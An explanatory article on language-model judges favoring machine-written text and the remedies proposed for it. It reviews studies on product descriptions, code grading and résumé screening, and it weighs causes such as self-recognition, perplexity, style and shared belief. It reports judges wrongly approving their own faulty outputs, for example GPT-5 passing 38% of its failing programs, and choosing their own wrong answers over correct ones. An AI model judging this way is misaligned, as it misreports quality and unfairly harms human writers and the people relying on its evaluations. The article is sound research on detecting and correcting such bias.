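# Remedies for language models' preference for machine-written text, and how they depend on its cause

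## What is machine-text favoritism, and why does its cause decide the remedy?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Since about 2023, developers and companies have also used these models to grade answers, rank rival chatbots, screen job applicants or pick products for shoppers. A model used this way is a judge, and the texts it scores or chooses between are the candidates. Machine-text favoritism is a judge's tendency to choose machine-written candidates more often than their quality warrants.

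The effect can be large. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) first reported an experiment that offered models a choice between product descriptions written by GPT-4 and by humans. In the experiment's final version, five models from 2023 and 2024 chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges, according to Żatuchin's count in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

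Researchers have proposed hiding who wrote each candidate, rewriting the candidates, correcting the scores, training the judge not to recognize its own text, and polling several models. Each remedy acts on a different step between the text and the verdict, so each depends on an assumption about what causes the favoritism and may do nothing if that assumption is wrong.

### How a language model judges

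*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two formats most relevant here. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two candidates, usually labeled A and B, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one candidate and gives it a number. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Single-answer grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and its grades depend on how leniently the judge scores. Leniency mostly cancels out in pairwise comparison because it helps both candidates equally.

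A judge model's verdict can be measured by degree. The model answers by predicting the next piece of text, so a researcher can read the probability it gave each possible answer. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide the probability of the answer "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, candidate A scores 0.75. When the judge gives grades instead, a researcher can average the possible grades, weighting each by its probability.

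Many judges also favor whichever candidate appears in a particular position, often the first, regardless of who wrote it. The size of this position bias depends heavily on the judge and the task. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that up to 53% of verdicts flipped with the order when judges had to choose between closely matched summaries. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that language-model judges released in 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the order changed.

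The standard precaution is to show every pair twice, once in each order. Papers differ in how they handle clashing verdicts. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same candidate wins both times, and call everything else a tie. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts a win if one order gives a winner and the other a tie. Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores. Suppose a judge scores the machine-written text 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, which cancels the position effect exactly if coming first gives either text the same advantage.

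Swapping the order to cancel position bias can also hide favoritism. A judge that always picks the first candidate will score 0.5 on every pair, whatever it might otherwise have favored. Laurito and colleagues give a milder case, in which a judge takes the first item 80% of the time and picks the machine text nine times in ten in the remaining 20%. Its overall share for machine text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 58%, which suggests only a slight preference even though the judge strongly favors machine text when position doesn't decide its choice. Swapping the order also doesn't reduce the favoritism itself, because the text is machine-written in either position.

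### Whose text does the judge favor?

Suppose that for each of many products, such as a kettle, the seller writes one description and a language model called Ash writes another. Three models choose between the two: Ash itself, Birch from the same developer, and Cedar from a different company. People with no stake in the choice pick Ash's description half the time, while Cedar picks it 65% of the time, Birch 70% and Ash 78%.

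Cedar is unrelated to Ash, so the 15 points by which it exceeds the human figure are shared preference, the favoritism that judges from different model families show toward any machine-written text. Birch shows another 5 points of same-family preference, which is extra favor toward a model from its own developer or lineage. The last 8 points, which only Ash shows, are own-model preference.

That subtraction assumes that all three judges favor machine text equally in general, and they may not. Suppose that, on another set of products, Ash as a judge picks Ash's descriptions 80% of the time and Cedar's 70%, while Cedar picks Ash's 70% of the time and its own 60%. Ash picks its own text ten points more often than Cedar does, but it also picks Cedar's text ten points more often than Cedar does. The models pick their own text 70% of the time on average and each other's text 70% of the time, so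 there is no own-model preference. Ash writes more appealing descriptions, and as a judge it also favors machine-written descriptions more than Cedar does.

Żatuchin does the same calculation with more models, splitting each share into the effect of the model that wrote the text, the effect of the model that judged it, and a remainder specific to models judging their own text. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to model families. They never give a judge its own text, and they hold the candidate's family fixed while changing the judge, so that a family of strong writers does not make its own judge look biased.

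These distinctions matter when ranking models. Some public rankings exclude the judge's own model and treat the problem as solved. This addresses own-model preference, but as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out, the judge can still favor models similar to itself.

### What might cause it

Knowing whose text a judge favors still leaves open why. There are five candidate biases, plus one explanation that is no bias at all.

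Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Researchers measure it by asking the model or by reading its internal states. If self-recognition explains favoritism, Ash picks its own kettle description because it identifies the description as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) separates this ability from the preference, because a model can favor text it wrote without recognizing it. The paper also uses "self" in an empirical sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. If recognition is the only cause, favoritism should be limited to the judge's own text and text the judge mistakes for its own.

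Wataoka and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that judges reward text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Perplexity, discussed below, measures this predictability, with lower values for more predictable text. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model, so a judge can appear to prefer its own text without recognizing it. The judge should also favor other models' text, in proportion to how predictable it finds that text.

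Judges trained on similar examples may also favor the same style, such as a brisk opening line followed by an orderly list of the kettle's features. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats both response style and the data used in the later stages of training as possible sources of self-preference. Text in a machine-like style is often predictable to a model, but not always. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine-written passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The style is typical of a machine, but a model that has not seen the request predicts the passage poorly because the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together.

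An identity label is a statement shown to the judge about who wrote a candidate. It is the only cause that lies wholly outside the candidate's text. The label can name a model, or it can be as generic as "your own selection" or "another language model", the phrases used in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its effect is easy to study because a researcher can change the label, even to a false one, without changing the candidate's text.

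Another cause is shared belief, which Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, use to mean agreement between a candidate's claims and the answer the judge would have given. A judge that would have chosen option C on a reading test tends to favor a candidate that chose C, and its own earlier answer will usually be C too. Shared belief can affect judgments more when the candidates are rival answers to an exam question than when they are descriptions of one kettle drawn from the same facts, because the descriptions give the judge little to agree or disagree with.

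Finally, the machine's text may be better. Chen and colleagues call a judge's choice of its own answer legitimate when that answer is objectively superior, and harmful when the other answer is. A judge that picks the clearer kettle description has made no error, even if the description came from a machine or from the judge itself, so a remedy that prevents that choice makes the judge worse.

### Perplexity

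Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in a text, a model assigns a probability given everything before it. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) )

Here L is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the text's first token, and so on, and the logarithms are natural. The result is the exponential of the negative mean log probability per token.

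If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the logarithms are about −0.693, −0.693, −1.386 and −1.386, which sum to −4.159. Their mean is −1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. In the example, it was choosing among slightly fewer than three. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model, and the minimum is 1, which a model would reach if it gave every token a probability of 1.

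Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. A second model that gives each of those four tokens a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of exactly 4 for the same text. We also can't safely compare raw values from different models, because models split text into tokens differently and L changes with the split, as *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) notes. For studying judges, the useful comparison is between one judge's perplexities for two candidates.

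Even so, models tend to agree about which texts are predictable. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of computer code, found that absolute perplexity values varied between models but the overall pattern was much the same, with related models agreeing most closely. Hans and colleagues base their detector of machine text on the related observation that human writing is less predictable to language models than machine writing is, including machine writing by other models. Because of this agreement, low perplexity can explain why a model prefers other models' text as well as its own. If Ash's prose is nearly as predictable to Cedar as Cedar's own, and the seller's prose is much less so, Cedar will favor Ash's description too.

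### Adding up a judge's score

One can put all of this into a simple sum. The score a judge gives a candidate is

score = leniency + quality + recognition + predictability + style + label + belief + position + chance

Each term is a number of points, positive or negative. Leniency is the same for every candidate a given judge reads, so it cancels when we subtract one candidate's score from another's. Position averages out when we present the two candidates in both orders. Apart from chance, the remaining difference in score is the difference in quality plus the differences in the five bias terms.

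Published statistical models have a similar form. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, model a judge's rating as the judge's general leniency, plus a multiple of the score that human experts gave, plus a bonus if the text is the judge's own and another if it comes from the judge's family. Without the human score, a judge that writes well would look biased merely for rating its own good work highly, and if a judge writes badly, the low quality of its text could mask a real bonus. But the bonuses depend only on who wrote the text, so they don't separate the reasons the judge liked it, as the terms in the sum above do. An own-text bonus of a quarter of a point could come entirely from recognition, entirely from predictability, or from both.

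A remedy can fail because of that gap. In the kettle example, suppose Ash is the judge and the seller's description is truly better by 0.3 points. Bias adds 0.6 points to Ash's own description, so it wins by 0.3, whatever the source of the bias. If all of the bias comes from a label that names Ash as the author, deleting the label makes the seller's description win, as it should, but if it all comes from predictability, deleting the label changes nothing.

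A remedy is harder to judge when the bias has more than one cause. Suppose 0.2 of the bias comes from the label and 0.4 from predictability. Deleting the label removes a third of the bias, but Ash's description still wins, now by 0.1. Anyone counting only wins would conclude that the remedy had failed.

The same arithmetic applies to juries, which combine the verdicts of several models by voting or averaging. Suppose a jury averages the scores of Ash, Cedar and one other unrelated model. If the 0.6 bonus comes from recognition, only Ash awards it, so the average bonus falls to 0.2 and the seller wins. If it comes from a taste in style that all three models share, the average bonus is still 0.6.

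The sum gives each remedy a prediction:

| Remedy | Terms it should shrink | Terms it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hide who wrote each candidate | label | recognition from the text itself, predictability, style, belief |
| Rewrite all candidates into one style | style, recognition that rests on wording, some predictability | label, belief |
| Correct scores for perplexity | predictability | recognition, label, belief, any liking for style beyond its predictability |
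| Train or steer the judge not to recognize its own text | recognition | predictability, style, label, belief |
| Use a jury of different models | whatever only one judge awards | whatever the judges have in common |

The table omits quality, which any of the remedies could affect. Rewriting can garble a good answer, and a correction for perplexity can penalize a text that is predictable because it is clear.

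The sum is a simplification, partly because its terms overlap. A judge's own answer is usually predictable to it, written in a familiar style and consistent with its beliefs, all at once. The judge may also recognize its answer through these features. Mahbub and Feng argue that it can do so by the wording or, failing that, by the opinion expressed. Good organization is part of both style and quality. The sum also cannot represent one cause gaining weight when another disappears. If that happens, a remedy could remove the term it targets and still leave the judge's choices unchanged.

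## Which causes does the evidence support?

No single cause fits all the experiments. When language models choose between a person's and a machine's description of the same product, models from different companies all tend to prefer the machine's, and any extra preference for their own text is too small to detect. When checking computer code, some models are many times more lenient toward their own mistakes than toward other models' mistakes. Some researchers have looked for favoritism and found none.

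### A taste the models share

Laurito and colleagues borrowed their design from studies of hiring discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. Their judges saw no names, so only the prose could reveal authorship. For products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's listing to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from the list. For scientific papers, the model received everything except the abstract and wrote a new one. Without a length instruction, the models wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals, so the prompt asked for about the same length. The judge then had to recommend one of the two products, or one of the two papers for a literature review, rather than say which text was better written.

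The version published in PNAS in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 abstracts and 250 film plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each described every item, and each chose between the human text and every model's text, which makes 25 pairings of writer and judge for each kind of item. In Żatuchin's counts, rebuilt from the public data, the models chose the machine-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films, averaged over the 25 pairings.

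Those shares mean little without a human comparison, and that comparison is the weakest part of the experiment. The human judges were research assistants, not shoppers or scientists, and they judged text from only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the 2024 version they made 214 choices involving GPT-4's product descriptions and 279 involving its abstracts. Unlike the models, they could answer "no preference", and the paper counted those answers in the total.

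Excluding the "no preference" answers hardly matters for products. It raises the assistants' share for GPT-4's descriptions from 28% to 30%, while seven of the eight judges in that version chose those descriptions about 80% of the time or more. The gap between assistants and judges is much narrower for abstracts. There the assistants' share for GPT-4 rises from 60% to 65%, and the same seven judges chose GPT-4's abstracts 70% to 82% of the time. Laurito and colleagues see discrimination against human writers in the product experiment and call the abstract results inconclusive. Yu responded to the PNAS article with a letter on AI-AI bias in decision-making systems, which was followed by a reply whose title lists datasets and human judges among its topics.

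### Does a judge add a bonus for its own model?

The same data can answer this. Żatuchin splits the machine text's share of choices into the effects already described:

share = average + writer + judge + γ (only if writer and judge are the same model) + remainder

In a complete grid like this one, own-model preference (γ) is the average of the five cells in which a model judges its own text, minus the average of the other twenty.

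| Items | Judge's own text | Other models' text | γ, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | −2.6 to +5.3 |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to +2.7 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | −1.3 to +12.1 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | −0.8 to +4.6 |

To test how easily chance could produce the pooled premium of +0.019, or 1.9 points, Żatuchin relabeled which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these labelings gave a premium at least as large.

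Films are the doubtful case. Only eight of the 120 labelings matched the film premium, and it would be highly significant in a conventional regression that treats each choice as independent. Żatuchin rejects that reading because the film results vary far more than the number of choices can explain. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries, for instance, the machine's share was 54%, 66% and 70% in three runs of the same test, and GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid answer more often each time. A real film premium of several points remains possible, since the film data alone had only a 42% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points.

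The pooled test was much stronger, with a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did, so any own-model preference in this setting is at most about a tenth the size of the shared preference.

Position bias could have hidden a premium for a model's own text, and in one case it nearly produced a false result. The order of the texts decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions, but only 26% of its verdicts on other models'. This lowered the share of verdicts favoring its own text from 83% to 63% and made it look biased against itself. Among the items it judged the same way in both orders, its own text had an advantage of 1.9 points.

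The re-analysis warrants caution for two reasons. First, Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the answer matters to the business, because a single text can appeal to all models if they share one taste. However, the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation, and they match the published values in all 75 cells. The second and more serious reason is that the five models are old, with none released after 2024.

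### Could the shared taste be good taste?

The two-way model can't show whether GPT-4 writes better descriptions or just has a style that all five judges happen to like. In either case, every judge will choose GPT-4's descriptions more often, and the difference will appear in the writer term.

The human data give some evidence that part of the writer term probably reflects quality, because people and models agreed that GPT-4 wrote better than GPT-3.5. All five model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than GPT-3.5's. The human assistants did too, by 36% to 29% in the published version, and for abstracts they favored GPT-4 by 60% to 46%.

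How much of the favoritism quality explains depends on the task. If we take the human assistants' choices as the measure of quality, GPT-4's abstracts deserved to win about 65% of the time, which accounts for half to three quarters of the judges' deviation from an even split. Quality explains none of the judges' preference in products, where the assistants preferred the sellers' own descriptions. Laurito and colleagues allow that models may be "superhuman" shoppers who notice something people miss, but think a bias toward machine prose is more likely. I see no reason to disagree about products, although a larger panel of real shoppers would provide better evidence than any argument.

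### Is the judge rewarding text it finds predictable?

In work first released in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues tested their familiarity account, the idea that judges favor predictable text. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one, so each pair of answers came with a human verdict.

One study measured how much each of eight models favored its own answers beyond what human votes warranted. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival answer. That 52-point gap was the largest of the eight, and three of the models were slightly biased against their own answers.

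In the perplexity test, the researchers took the difference between the judge's perplexities for the two answers in each pair and grouped pairs with similar differences. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first answer. Four of the six models tested favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For those four models, the results at a given difference in perplexity looked much the same in both sets.

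The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were unavailable, so the familiarity account has never been tested on the model with by far the largest bias. A further check found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also followed perplexity more closely than people did, but it used only other models' answers, so it could not repeat the own-text comparison.

Predictability may also be a proxy for something else, such as style. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it can't see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may favor answers written the way it usually answers, which is closer to a preference for a style than for predictable words.

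Familiarity fits Żatuchin's result, even though a model's own text is usually the most predictable to it. Suppose that, for Ash, log perplexity is 3.0 for the seller's kettle description, 2.1 for Cedar's and 2.0 for its own, and that Ash favors a description over the seller's in proportion to how much lower its log perplexity is. Cedar's description then has an advantage of 0.9 and Ash's own has an advantage of 1.0, so only a tenth of Ash's favor for its own text is own-model preference. If Ash favored its own text over the seller's by 30 points, own-model preference would account for 3 of them, which Żatuchin's test could easily have missed.

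### Where familiarity falls short

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared how judges treated texts with similar perplexity. The judges answered a separate yes-or-no question about each requirement for a text. A computer can check whether a text meets IFEval's requirements, such as "no commas", and whether a program passes LiveCodeBench's tests. HealthBench has doctors' criteria for medical advice, and for those the study used the majority vote of five large models as the reference.

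Their measure of self-preference is a ratio. The numerator is the share of requirements failed by the judge's own outputs that the judge wrongly marked as met, and the denominator is the same share for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the two checkable benchmarks, a judge can't get a high ratio by writing better answers, because every pass counted is a proven mistake.

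GPT-5 had the highest ratio. Its programs failed 337 of the LiveCodeBench tests, and as a judge it marked 128 (38%) of those failures as passes. The average for unrelated models' programs was 1.9%, which gives a ratio of about 20. Most judges had much lower ratios, such as 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B.

For the nine judges with openly available weights, Pombal and colleagues sorted all outputs into four groups by the judge's perplexity. If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges within each group should wrongly pass their own failures about as often as other models' failures, giving a ratio of about 1. In the most predictable group, the ratio was 1.48 for code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical advice, and 0.94 for instruction-following, where the interval included 1. The medical ratio is statistically distinguishable from 1, but the difference is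 tiny. A judge that wrongly passed 30% of other models' failures would pass about 31% of its own.

The code result is harder to explain by familiarity, but it isn't decisive. The group covers a quarter of all outputs, so the judge's own programs may still be the most predictable ones in it. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own outputs to settle the question. In one of them, the interval for code runs from 0 to 44.

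The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and split the judge's own outputs by the answer:

| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge claimed the output | Ratio when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval (instructions) | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

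Only the code results support Pombal and colleagues' conclusion that judges' self-preference differs clearly between outputs they recognize as their own and outputs they don't. For instructions, the intervals for the two groups overlap, and for medical advice, the judges showed no self-preference even toward outputs they claimed as their own.

If recognition simply added a bonus, the judge would treat its own unrecognized outputs like other models' outputs, and the ratio would be 1 rather than below 1. One explanation is that judges claim programs that look correct to them and deny writing those that look faulty, so their approval leads to the claim rather than the reverse. Another is that judges also claim many of the other models' outputs and reward those too, which would raise the average in the denominator. Splitting the other models' outputs by whether the judge claims them would help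 distinguish these explanations, because real and mistaken recognition should earn the same bonus.

Shared belief is a third possible explanation for the code results. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program will probably misunderstand it the same way when it checks the program. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing outputs that the twelve judges found about equally hard to grade, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But that control accounts only for errors that every judge misses, not for errors that only GPT-5 misses, which are the ones a shared belief would produce. Length also complicates the interpretation, because across all twelve judges the ratio for code rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest.

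Żatuchin found a similar contrast in an older experiment. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, gave four models questions with two background passages each, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin's method gives an own-model premium of 14.8 points in this experiment. Unlike the product descriptions, though, a passage that a model writes to answer a question usually contains the answer the model would have given anyway, so a preference for its own text is hard to separate from a preference for text that agrees with its answer.

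### Can recognition and familiarity come apart?

Self-recognition and predictability are hard to separate as causes because a model may recognize its text partly by how predictable it is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It measures entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its predictions over the possible next tokens. Unlike perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

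Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by one another. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The gap grew with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. For a large model, this is equivalent to choosing among 10% to 50% more equally likely options when reading another model's text. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such gap before assistant training.

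Surprise is part of the mechanism. The models have an internal signal for how unexpected the latest token was, and when the researchers pushed activations toward high surprise, entropy rose. This kind of recognition therefore depends partly on familiarity. An experiment that compares texts of equal perplexity removes some of the recognition along with the familiarity, so the loss of either could explain any drop in the models' preference for machine-written text.

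Explicit recognition seems to work differently. G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone had inserted words at the start of its answer. The model compared the answer with the topic it had planned to write about. When they replaced its stored plan with one from another prompt, its verdict flipped, and the part of the change that involved the surprise signals had no effect. They suggest that two separate routes may explain why perplexity predicts preferences in Wataoka and colleagues' data but poorly predicted Llama 3 8B's claims of authorship in a 2025 study by Ackerman and Panickssery. But a model judging a text in a new conversation has no stored plan to compare it with, so this route may be of little use to it.

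Two of G. and Lindsey's five models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, were also among the five in the PNAS experiment. Both register their own text internally, yet the PNAS experiment shows no detectable own-model preference. The two studies used different prompts, and G. and Lindsey did not ask the models to judge anything. Still, the results together suggest that a model can register its own text without favoring it by much.

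Models are poor at recognizing their own writing when asked outright. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, write 100 short and 100 longer texts each. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked only whether they had written it themselves, they averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

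Up to 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts, and the models' written reasoning often linked high quality with those names. A judge that makes this error attaches its own incorrect author label to the text. By contrast, GLM-4.5 attributed nearly half of all the texts to itself.

These results weaken the idea that judges consciously identify and reward their own work, but they don't rule out less explicit recognition. A wrong answer can come from reluctance to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should say "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Panickssery and colleagues linked stronger recognition to stronger self-preference, but they worked with different models and with summaries, so both findings can be correct.

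### Where researchers found no favoritism

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested whether a language model that grades search results favors machine-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded how relevant the original and rewritten versions were to the query. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades, whereas a judge that favored machine text should have graded them higher. This counts against a general preference for machine-written or predictable prose, even within one model family. It is weaker evidence against a preference that appears when a judge chooses between two similar texts, because this judge graded passages one at a time for relevance, which leaves less room for style to affect the result.

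The same judge did strongly favor search results ranked by other language models. On one dataset, human graders scored a ranking built from human relevance labels at 0.892 out of 1 and the best model-made ranking at 0.747. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored them at 0.864 and 0.947. The 0.892 is inflated, because the same human labels were used to build the ranking and to score it. But humans wrote the passages in both rankings, so neither style nor authorship can explain the reversal. The judge and the ranking models probably shared beliefs about what makes a passage relevant, and they may sometimes have been right.

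*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested for self-preference under conditions that favored self-recognition. Models from four mid-tier families wrote a draft and then, in the same context, decided whether to accept a correction that a program had verified. Fresh models made the same decision about drafts they had not written. The acceptance rates differed by 5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the test detected no self-preference, but it can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. When models rejected a good correction to their own draft, they cited a supposed flaw in the correction 97% of the time, though that may not be the real reason.

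This agrees fairly well with Pombal and colleagues' results for the same kind of task, where only two of twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Judges also differ a great deal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of 20 judges favored their own text and nine disfavored it, so an average near zero can hide strong biases in opposite directions.

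### Who should favor whom

Each cause implies a different pattern of favor among judges and writers:

| Cause | Whom the judge should favor | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Itself, and any writer it mistakes for itself | Equal favor for text it claims and text it disowns |
| Predictability | Itself most, then models that write similarly, and people least | Favor that remains when perplexity is truly equal |
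| Style | Anyone who writes in the style, including a person | Favor that survives when all candidates share one style |
| Identity label | Whoever the label names, even falsely | No change when the label changes |
| Shared belief | Anyone who gives the judge's own answer, including a person | Equal favor for answers the judge shares and answers it rejects |
| Quality | Whoever wrote the better text | Experts or an objective test siding with the other text |

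Awuni and colleagues measured same-family preference, which several causes could explain. Birch may misidentify Ash's text as its own, assign it high probability, favor its style, or share the beliefs it expresses.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of a stated identity with word-association tests in which models matched positive and negative words to the names of AI systems. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it assigned every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT in three of four versions of the test. The test included no candidate text that the model could recognize or find predictable, so the preference must have come from the stated identity.

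The difference between these patterns matters to people whose writing is judged by a model, such as job applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied whether models that screen applicants favor content resembling their own output. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) reports that such models may systematically prefer résumés that the same model wrote. If that preference comes from a model recognizing its own writing, applicants benefit from guessing which model the employer uses. If it comes from a style that most models share, applicants can benefit from using almost any model, and those who write their résumés without help are at a disadvantage.

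## How can one tell whether a remedy has removed bias?

If an employer applies a remedy to a screening model that favors résumés it wrote itself, a drop in how often the model picks them doesn't show that the remedy removed any bias. Those résumés may have been better than the others, in which case the screening got worse. If the remedy rewrote the résumés, it may have garbled them. Or the model may now be choosing more or less at random, which would move its choices toward an even split whatever it favored before.

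### Harmful and legitimate choices

A judge's self-win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks its own text. Suppose Ash judges 100 pairs, each containing one correct answer and one wrong one. Ash wrote the correct answer in 70 pairs and the wrong one in the other 30. Two different remedies both cut its self-win rate from 80% to 68%:

| | Picks its own correct answer (of 70) | Picks its own wrong answer (of 30) | Self-win rate | Correct verdicts |
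|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 65 | 15 | 80% | 80 |
| Remedy A | 63 | 5 | 68% | 88 |
| Remedy B | 53 | 15 | 68% | 68 |

Remedy A mostly stops Ash from harmfully preferring its own wrong answers, while Remedy B only stops it from legitimately preferring its own correct ones. The harmful rate alone isn't enough to judge a remedy either, because a judge that always rejected its own text would have a harmful rate of zero but get 70 of these 100 pairs wrong.

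Chen and colleagues measured both kinds in 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rival models, on mathematics problems (MATH500), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Only pairs with exactly one correct answer counted toward these two measures:

- The legitimate share is the fraction of a judge's votes for itself in which its answer was the correct one.
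- The harmful rate is the fraction of its wrong answers that it chose anyway, over a correct rival.

For Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, the legitimate share in mathematics was about 97% and the harmful rate was 86%. Both can be high because the judge is seldom wrong. If it is right in 190 of 200 pairs and chooses its own answer in 95% of those, that is about 180 legitimate choices. Choosing its own answer in 86% of the other ten pairs adds only about nine harmful ones.

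So most of a strong judge's self-preference is legitimate, at least against the rivals tested. On general knowledge, 93% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were legitimate against Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, but only 45% were against GPT-4o. People usually want a judge to separate models of similar strength, and the high averages for strong judges don't apply to those comparisons. For weak judges, even the averages are low. Only a third of Llama-3.2-3B's votes for itself on general knowledge were legitimate.

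The 86% also needs some care because it is an unweighted average over the seven rivals. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, which seem to have been the strongest. The weaker rivals can't often have been right where Qwen was wrong, so each of those 100% rates probably rests on a handful of questions.

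### What a panel of models can't measure

Essays and product descriptions have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* replaces the key with a "gold" panel of three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracts the panel's preference from the judge's:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own text − gold panel's win rate for the same text

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, its rival Llama-3.1-70B gave them 50.0%, and the panel serving as the gold judge gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore −2.2 points, which means that if anything it underrated its own answers. Comparing its ratings with Llama's alone would have suggested a small self-preference.

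The subtraction works if the panel's own biases are small or average out to zero. Shared preference doesn't average out, because by definition the panel's members are biased in the same direction. In the kettle example, Ash's description won 50% of the time with people as judges, 65% with Cedar and 78% with Ash itself. With a panel of models like Cedar, Ash's DBG score would be 13 points, although Ash exceeds the human figure by 28. If a remedy removed the whole shared preference from every model, Ash's figure would fall to 63% and the panel's to 50%. The DBG score would still be 13, even though the remedy had eliminated more than half of the favoritism.

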